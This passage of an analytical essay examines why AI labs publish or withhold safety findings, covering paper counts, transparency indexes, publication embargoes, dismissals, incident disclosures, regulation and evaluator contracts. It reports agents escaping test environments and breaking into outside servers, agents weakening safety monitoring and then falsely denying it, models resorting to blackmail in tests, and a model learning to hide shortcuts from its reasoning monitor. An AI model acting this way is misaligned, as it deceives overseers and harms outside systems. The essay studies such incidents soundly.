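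Neither reason involves scientific credit, which incident reports rarely earn. A detailed account of an AI incident could cause a lab the same trouble, because explaining why a model misbehaved may mean describing how the lab trained and monitored it.

Twelve interviews can show how people inside these companies think, but not how common each view is. People who agree to discuss data sharing with academics may also be unusually interested in it. And employees may describe their company's reasons differently than its lawyers and executives would.

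Companies that guard their own data may still accept a rule that applies to everyone. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (July 2026) reported that researchers wanted robotaxi companies to record airbag deployments and grade injuries on an established scale, as other federal crash databases do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also wanted American regulators to make every company disclose how many miles its vehicles had driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo, a robotaxi company, supported stronger reporting requirements and said better data would help build public trust.

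A company with a good safety record has an interest in such a rule because it makes competitors with worse records publish their figures too. The proposed figures also reveal much less about a company's software than the detailed recordings its engineers learn from. A similar rule could require AI labs to report how often their models caused serious harm and how heavily people used those models, but not to explain each failure. Customers and regulators could then compare the labs, but other developers would still have to work out for themselves how to prevent the same failures.

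## What AI companies publish on safety and what staff say is held back

AI companies publish a good deal of safety research and some accounts of their own failures, and no law requires most of it. Researchers have counted the companies' papers and graded their disclosures. It is harder to find out what the companies hold back, because the evidence comes mainly from current and former employees.

### Counts of papers

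For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or at six leading American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research.

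The reported total of 9,439 generative AI papers probably counts the safety papers twice. The separate totals for companies and universities add up to only 8,261, and the difference is 1,178, exactly the number of safety papers. The table uses the smaller total. With the larger one, about one in eight papers would be a safety paper.

| Authors at | Safety papers | All generative AI papers | Safety share |
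|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 383 | 2,157 | 18% |
| Universities | 795 | 6,104 | 13% |
| Both groups | 1,178 | 8,261 | 14% |

Safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities'. Companies may be keener to publish on safety, or they may keep more of their other research secret. If a company stopped publishing its methods for making models more capable, safety's share of its papers would rise even if it published no additional safety papers.

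Company researchers who publish get plenty of credit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. Fame may explain some of this, since in the protein races a well-known team that lost to an obscure one still got more than half of the citations. Either way, staff at these companies have a strong personal reason to publish.

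Credit for being first does less to explain which subjects the companies neglect. Only 4 per cent of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems in everyday use, such as misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medical or financial settings. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to avoid findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators. Yet universities, which have no products to protect, devoted only 6 per cent of theirs to these problems.

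Limited access to data probably explains part of the universities' low figure. Companies hold the records of what people ask their models and what goes wrong, and outsiders see very little of either. Keeping this data secret can therefore prevent outside research before there are any findings to suppress.

A study by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, and his colleagues makes the AI industry look less open. The study, which 许 (2026) describes in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), covers all 317 private AI companies valued above $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025. The researchers counted a paper only if a company employee was its first author or its corresponding author, who answers questions about it. They found 2,077 such papers, a third of them preprints, and more than half of the companies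 had none.

OpenAI alone drew almost 40 per cent of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. That number is low partly because many employees aren't researchers, and because a paper usually has only one or two people in the leading positions, which leaves out most of the staff on a large project. The study covers AI research of every kind, and it excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft because they are not private companies.

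Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, said that drug companies can patent what they publish, but AI companies often gain little by publishing. This explanation fits the bargaining model of Gans and colleagues. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the example of Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google to use them.

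If this explanation is right, companies should be more willing to publish safety methods that competitors can't use to improve their products. The Ioannidis study can't test this prediction, because it doesn't separate safety research from other research.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, pointed out that many companies publish through blogs and technical reports instead, which the study didn't track. A paper count can also miss *system cards*, which companies release with a new model to describe how they tested it and what problems they found. Strauss and colleagues did collect material from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, but not from Meta's.

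The main problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how much research they finish, and better counting of published papers would not solve it. The 383 company papers might be nearly all of their safety findings or a tenth of them. A count also can't show whether a paper appeared a year late or omits a detail that another lab would need to use the method.

### Grades for transparency

Transparency indexes measure how much companies tell the public about their models and policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. But the new edition made several of its 100 indicators harder to satisfy and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*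 (2025). Either change could have lowered the average even if no company had become more secretive.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) described the industry as withholding key information. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and had more contact with the index's researchers scored considerably higher, and one of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Low scores may therefore partly reflect the work of writing information up, and some of the missing information may never have existed in publishable form.

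Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all five scored in the middle of the table. The index suggests that they want to avoid a low score but see little benefit in a high one. A company that seeks only to avoid embarrassment has no reason to tell the public more than its competitors do. A race for credit, by contrast, gives an extra reward to whoever comes first.

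In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on information sharing. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B+. Two companies received a B-, and the other six received between D+ and D-. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic first in every domain except risk assessment.

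All nine companies could earn scientific credit for safety findings, so that opportunity can't explain a gap this wide. The companies may value credit differently, but they also have different customers, regulators and founders.

A company could get a good grade for describing its policies while keeping its best safety technique secret. It could also publish many techniques but few test results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that frontier models rarely come with results on standard tests of responsible behaviour. Running a well-known test brings little credit for originality, and a poor result would embarrass the company.

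### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. They had to persuade several colleagues to approve a paper, and the company imposed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered "strategic". Former researchers said DeepMind had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals.

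These people knew the rules and what had happened to their own papers, but they couldn't say how much safety research the rules delayed. Researchers who left in frustration may also have been more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, they are unlikely to be mistaken about something as specific as an embargo.

Trade secrecy is the likelier motive for a fixed six-month delay in publishing, since the delay gives the company time to use a method in its products before competitors can read about it. Credit explains the delay poorly, because a company that wanted only credit would publish finished work immediately, or hold back an intermediate result until it had the larger one.

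The researchers pay for that delay with a higher risk of being scooped. Suppose that when a DeepMind team finishes a paper, one rival team is still working on the same result and needs another year on average. If the waiting time follows the exponential distribution used in Ana's example, the chance that the rival finishes during the embargo is

1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39 per cent.

With three such rivals, the chance that at least one finishes is 78 per cent. If losing a race reduced a paper's citations by 21 per cent, as it did for proteins, the embargo would reduce the team's expected citations by about 8 per cent with one rival and 16 per cent with three. Researchers who overestimate the penalty as badly as the structural biologists did would expect to lose about 23 per cent with one rival.

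The embargo doesn't threaten the team's credit for being first if nobody else can make the discovery, as with a flaw in an unreleased Gemini model. Researchers who care about credit have good reason to resist an embargo on a new technique, which others could publish first, but much less reason to resist one on an embarrassing test result, the kind of finding the public might most want to see quickly.

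DeepMind has continued to publish safety research. In the same month as the newspaper's report, it released a paper of more than a hundred pages on its approach to making highly capable AI safe. The company has not made public how often it classes safety papers as strategic.

### A ban on criticism

DeepMind's staff had a different complaint in November 2026. Their contracts contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company even after they left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that staff were petitioning their managers to remove the clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to George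 Orwell's *1984*.

Google replied that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It had begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One anonymous employee told the Post that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate.

A non-disparagement clause is narrower than a confidentiality agreement. It could deter a researcher from saying that Gemini had failed a safety test or that her former team had ignored a warning. It wouldn't stop her from describing a new way to make models safer, though her duty to protect trade secrets might. A clause that restricts criticism but not praise looks like an attempt to protect the company's reputation.

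The chance to earn credit for revealing an important flaw would encourage some former employees to disclose what they found. But that matters little to someone who thinks she might have to pay a lawyer to defend her right to do so. Even a clause that Google never enforces could therefore keep some findings private, particularly those of people without much money.

### Accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

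Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025) that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. Another former employee, a policy researcher, said that getting approval to publish had become harder over several years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. A former member of the technical staff said that the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, had mostly been free to publish.

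They could both be right. They did different work, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in 2024, so the more favourable account may be out of date.

The reported preference for problems with solutions makes it hard to identify the role of credit. A company that wants to avoid bad press and a researcher who fears being scooped would both wait to announce a flaw until they had a fix. Knowing who asked for the delay helps distinguish the two motives. In this account the company asked, which suggests the concern was reputation, since a researcher worried about being scooped would have asked to wait.

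Anthropic employees described a more open policy. One said in late 2023 that the company published safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the time it would take to write. Current employees have a reason to speak well of their employer, but the explanation about time is plausible, since the geneticists who refused requests for data also cited effort more often than any other reason.

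Unpublished ideas can still spread. The former member of OpenAI's technical staff said breakthroughs tended to spread informally. Informal sharing helps nearby labs much more than a university group in another country or a lab in China. The person who had the idea may also get no credit, because a conversation leaves no public record of when they had it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

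Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow company policy while OpenAI was still developing its rules for an unprecedented investigation. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve *monitorability*, the ability to detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

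Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email account, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She had asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the company didn't, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on the monitorability of a new OpenAI model.

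OpenAI said of the safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

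However, Korbak wrote in a post on X, quoted by Forlini, that OpenAI had told him in person it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, and both sides have reputations to protect. The researchers know what they did and what their managers told them, but they may not know everything the investigation found. OpenAI hasn't published the details, though it may have legal or privacy reasons not to discuss former staff.

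OpenAI says the issue is protecting sensitive information, while the three researchers say the company put its near-term interests ahead of safety. Neither side describes a dispute about credit. A private conversation with METR doesn't establish who made a discovery first, and nobody has said that the researchers were trying to publish a result before a rival.

The dismissals could affect openness either way. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work with outsiders. They had talked to people inside the company, but as dismissed employees they are not neutral. If they are right, the dismissals will mostly harm private exchanges, in which researchers share findings too sensitive or too unfinished to publish. Staff who are unsure what the rules allow may share less than they could.

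The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be useful whoever is right about the dismissals. It also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI hasn't ended that work so far, and in November it announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

### Reports of their own failures

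Some disclosures are bad publicity. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Anthropic described four break-ins by its models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told in their instructions that everything was a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. They broke into real systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

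Why would a company publish such things? One possibility is that it expects somebody else to reveal them. Let C be the cost of reporting an incident voluntarily, E the larger cost if an outsider exposes it, and q the chance of exposure. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

C < q × E.

If exposure would do the company twice as much harm as confession, it is in the company's interest to report any incident that is more likely than not to come out. Hugging Face had reason to investigate a break-in on its own servers, so the chance of exposure was probably high. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Anthropic's incidents, which also involved other organisations' systems. This explanation doesn't require the company or its staff to care about credit.

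The desire for credit for being first is a weaker explanation for why companies disclose problems that stayed inside the company. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. An outsider would have had trouble discovering either case. OpenAI may have wanted to warn others, or to persuade regulators and the public that it was being candid after a difficult summer.

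The timing of the disclosures suggests that reputation mattered, and that admitting an incident can do less harm to a company's reputation after a rival has admitted one. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Anthropic published its first incidents on 30 July, and CNN and the Indian Express reported similar admissions by Meta in August and by Google in September. Each accident looks less unusual once several companies have had the same kind. But the first incident may also simply have led the other companies to search their own records.

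Reports did not always come quickly. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June, several months before the October total. In June one of its agents breached an Australian government health-insurance portal, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) says that OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. Investigations take time, and OpenAI may not have discovered the breach immediately, but researchers racing for credit would still have wanted a publicly dated report much sooner.

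The first company to describe a worrying behaviour can also get more blame than credit. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its new Claude model sometimes resorted to blackmail in constructed tests, and that the model might email the media or the police about a user's apparent crimes. Much of the press coverage treated this as a problem with Claude. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and found blackmail among its competitors' models too. Anthropic had reason to publish that study for both credit and reputation, because it brought the researchers attention for a broader discovery and made Claude look less unusual.

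Google's account of a training error is the hardest to explain by fear of exposure. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), the company said it had accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so the penalty had partly taught it not to disclose them.

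This happened during training, and probably nobody outside Google would have found out. OpenAI researchers had already warned in 2025 that penalising a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, so under the priority rule Google could expect only modest credit for confirming the danger in a real training run. Such confirmation is still useful to other labs.

Google did have another reason to publish, because it could use the error to defend its policy of not normally penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A mistake that the company has corrected, and that shows its usual practice is sensible, is much less embarrassing than one it can't fix. Readers see only the incidents that companies choose to describe, which may be the ones with the most reassuring endings.

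### What the law requires

The law requires AI companies to publish some safety information. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they are meeting binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The two differ in how much information developers are expected to give the public and how much they are expected to give officials.

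| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of the largest models, with further duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Companies that sign, with safety duties for the most capable models |
| What the public gets | The risk plan and a report on each new model, with redactions for trade secrets and security | Summaries of the risk plan and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
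| What officials get | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Fuller plans and model reports, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

The simplest explanation for why a large company publishes a risk plan and the basic contents of its model reports is therefore that the law requires it. Legal duty doesn't explain why a company would publish a detailed analysis of why a model misbehaved. Neither set of rules requires a company to publish a new safety technique or tell other developers about a method that failed.

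California also doesn't seem to require companies to report most of the incidents they published in 2026. The state's SB 53 defines critical incidents largely in terms of death, injury or catastrophe. The definition also covers cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's two monitoring cases come close to that description. A break-in that exposed some records but hurt nobody probably doesn't count as a critical incident.

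Even when the law requires an incident report, the report goes to California's emergency-services office and is exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without identifying details. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank with officials, but other developers may wait a long time to learn from an incident, and the engineer who worked out what went wrong gets no public credit.

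Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* than those that didn't. The difference came mostly from what they disclosed about how their models are used after release. Signing may have made them more open, or more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

### Research notes on company blogs

Credit better explains why lab researchers post early-stage findings online. Anthropic and OpenAI both have blogs for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, also publishes collections of short updates and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting.

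Like a forum post, a signed and dated note lets Ana claim some of the credit for step 1 before she has finished step 2. She would probably get less credit for a finding in the middle of a long system card, because readers tend to attribute the card to the company. If she hopes to change jobs, she has reason to want a separate note.

The company gets the usual benefits of publishing too, and the commercial risk is small if it can stop staff from posting anything valuable to competitors. However, an unfinished idea might help a rival more than a finished result that the lab has already put into its product, so these blogs are also some evidence that lab staff want to be useful.

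Negative results are a harder test of openness, because researchers who work only for credit would usually keep them private. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team posted *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break a model's internal activity into parts people can understand. The team had hoped they would help detect harmful requests, but a simpler method worked better. The team said it would give the tools lower priority. Publishing this could save other groups months of work on the same approach.

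The DeepMind team may have got more credit for publishing its negative results on sparse autoencoders than such results usually bring, though it appeared to be helping its rivals for nothing. Many researchers were working on sparse autoencoders at the time, and DeepMind had released a large set of them for others to use, so its change of mind was news. A failed method that nobody had heard of would attract far less attention, and a busy researcher might reasonably leave it unpublished.

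## Contracts that decide what outside evaluators and flaw finders may publish

Staff at a frontier lab need their employer's permission to publish. Outside evaluators, which test a lab's models or practices under an agreement with the lab, have no product to protect and build their reputations by publishing. But they can examine an unreleased model, or the records of how the lab trained it, only if the lab agrees, and the lab can attach conditions.

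Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees, an arrangement called *embedded evaluation*.

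An evaluator with exclusive access to a model mostly doesn't have to race others for credit, and neither does a lab that finds a flaw in its own unreleased model. But the evaluator gets credit only if the model's developer lets it publish, and other scientists will value its report more if they can check the evidence.

### Promises and negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

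According to these people, the companies feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The two sides were discussing whether lab employees should watch evaluators at work, and whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings with the labs, told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require information the lab considers crucial intellectual property.

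The companies partly disputed this account in replies summarised by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said the evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large.

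The anonymous sources may want to put pressure on the other side in the negotiation, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account, since a right to approve a report is also a right to block it. The talks were moving quickly. The sources said both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

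A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish conclusions the public could rely on. None of these reasons concerns credit. A lab might also cut a discovery from an evaluator's report to save it for its own researchers, but nobody in these negotiations has accused either lab of that.

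### What the agreements allow

On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside AI models). Some of the evaluators have described their terms in detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
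|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the report | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research will publish two reports | Transluce has editorial control |
| What the lab may cut | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator announce cuts? | Yes, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was cut | Yes, and how the cuts affect its conclusions | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

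The lack of a veto appeared in headlines, such as 春夏冬's (2026) *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six people from METR employee-like access, with no veto over publication of risk analysis"). But even without a veto, a lab that can remove any non-public information can make a report much less informative.

METR's first large report under such terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

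METR used its right to announce the cuts, and printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If an evaluator had no such right, a lab could remove evidence without hurting its reputation, because readers wouldn't know anything was missing. Readers who know about the cuts can discount a conclusion that rests on hidden evidence. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

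OpenAI's agreements also contain restrictions that careful wording can't get around. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Outsiders know least about these models. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act on them. But other researchers can't learn from the unpublished results, and Transluce will get no scientific credit for them.

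*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms governing what Apollo Research may publish from its conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The timing of publication is also negotiable, and OpenAI can ask evaluators to postpone it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles for outside assessments included time to fix problems before the findings came out. A delay makes good sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for evidence that a model misleads its users, who could be more careful if they knew. An evaluator with exclusive access can accept a delay without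 being scooped, but its report may then describe a model that the lab has already replaced.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports came out in May and November, each about three months after the report. This doesn't show that Anthropic delayed them, because careful reviews take time and METR may not have received the material at once. To measure any delay, readers would need to know when METR finished its work and when it first sent Anthropic a draft.

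### Limits on access

A lab can also influence a report by limiting what the evaluator sees. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, where they can read models' raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts of earlier test runs. OpenAI must approve the staff members and any request for further access.

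In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees may also be wary of talking to evaluators after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about communication with outsiders.

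OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. An early pilot may reasonably start small, especially when outsiders handle a company's most valuable secrets. But limits on access can do more damage than redactions, because an evaluator can't describe evidence it never knew existed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding.

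Two of the agreements reduce this problem, because a lab that refuses a reasonable request has to expect readers to hear about it. Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work.

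Under Goodfire's agreement, by contrast, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reason to treat Goodfire as a check on the company.

### Does dependence make evaluators softer?

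An evaluator that wants to come back next year has a reason to be polite. Let G be the extra credit it earns by publishing a candid report instead of a milder one, V the value of its future access to the lab, and p the amount by which candour raises the chance of losing that access. An evaluator that cares only about credit should be candid if

G > p × V.

Suppose an evaluator gains 2 units of credit from candour and 20 from future access. It would then do better to soften its report if candour raises the chance of losing access by more than 10 percentage points. If it could move its staff to another lab, losing access might reduce its credit by only 8 units, and the threshold would rise to 25 points. The proposed ban on working at two labs at once would protect trade secrets, but it could also make evaluators more dependent on the lab they are in.

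On this account, access matters more than payment. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But an embedded evaluator needs the lab's cooperation to do its work, so some operational dependence is unavoidable.

Credit should push evaluators to be candid if readers can recognise candour. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Scientists could then judge which evaluators were competent and tough, and labs would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra, who works with METR, acknowledges that trade secrets make complete openness impossible. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for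 instance, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

She also points out that competitors learn about each other's safety practices mainly from published documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report. Details that would help a rival copy a safety practice can also help it build models faster, and at present the lab usually decides which effect matters more.

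METR's record is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that critics lose their access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

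METR remained willing to disagree with Anthropic afterwards. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

In both reviews, though, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR may have been right. In May it cited its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. But an evaluator that criticised a lab's reasoning and never its conclusions would have the same record. METR is also unusually well known, so a lab that dropped it after a harsh report would attract attention. A new firm whose report needs Anthropic's approval is in a weaker position, so we can infer little from METR's experience about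 how such a firm would behave.

Evaluators' own accounts are useful, but evaluators have a relationship with the company to protect. Sato, who worked on METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, listed what METR had removed from its public report, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an earlier report to OpenAI. Sato said the cuts had no effect on METR's conclusions or tone. He thought a company review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

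Comparing drafts would be a better test. METR published two versions of its May review, one written about Anthropic's original report and one written in anticipation of changes to that report, with an appendix on the differences. It told readers to rely on the first. If evaluators always published both versions, outsiders could count how often criticism became milder after the lab had seen it. The unredacted report that Transluce will send to OpenAI's board committee could allow the same check if someone independent later compared it with the public one.

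Researchers could also compare evaluators that have access to a lab with those that don't, when both test the same released model. The results would be hard to interpret, because evaluators with more information might have good reasons to be less worried, and labs may choose evaluators that were already sympathetic. It would help to follow the same evaluator before and after it gained access, and to have readers rate the severity of its language without knowing when it was written.

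Publication delays would be easier to study if evaluators used sealed deposits like those in structural biology, which would record when they finished each report. If embarrassing reports then took much longer to appear than reassuring ones, and security fixes didn't explain the difference, that would be strong evidence that labs or evaluators were holding back bad news. Researchers could also check whether the most critical evaluators had their agreements renewed less often. With only a handful of embedded evaluators, this would take years.

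### Finding flaws without a contract

Anyone who can use a released model can look for flaws in it without an agreement with the lab. Flaw finders then compete for credit again, and they may have no protection if the lab objects to how they found a flaw.

Under coordinated disclosure, the custom in software security, someone who finds a flaw waits to publish it until the vendor has a fix ready or an agreed period runs out. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between finders and vendors, allows 45 days by default.

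The custom lets finders wait to publish without losing credit. Vendors usually thank the finder by name in their public notice, and her private report is dated, so someone who finds the same flaw a month later can't easily claim to have been first. The flaw may also receive a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. OpenAI often reserves this number as soon as it has confirmed a flaw and begun to fix it, and gives it to the finder before anything becomes public.

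A deadline matters because acknowledgment doesn't fully protect a finder against someone who publishes without telling the vendor. Suppose one rival is looking for the same flaw and takes a year on average to find it, with an exponential waiting time as in the example of Ana and Ben. The rival has about a 22 per cent chance of finding it during a 90-day wait. That would rise to 63 per cent if the vendor could keep the finder waiting for a year.

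Deadlines also give vendors a reason to hurry. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. For a vendor with a 1 per cent chance of releasing a repair each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Vendors may have become faster for other reasons, so this trend is weaker evidence for deadlines than the 2010 comparison.

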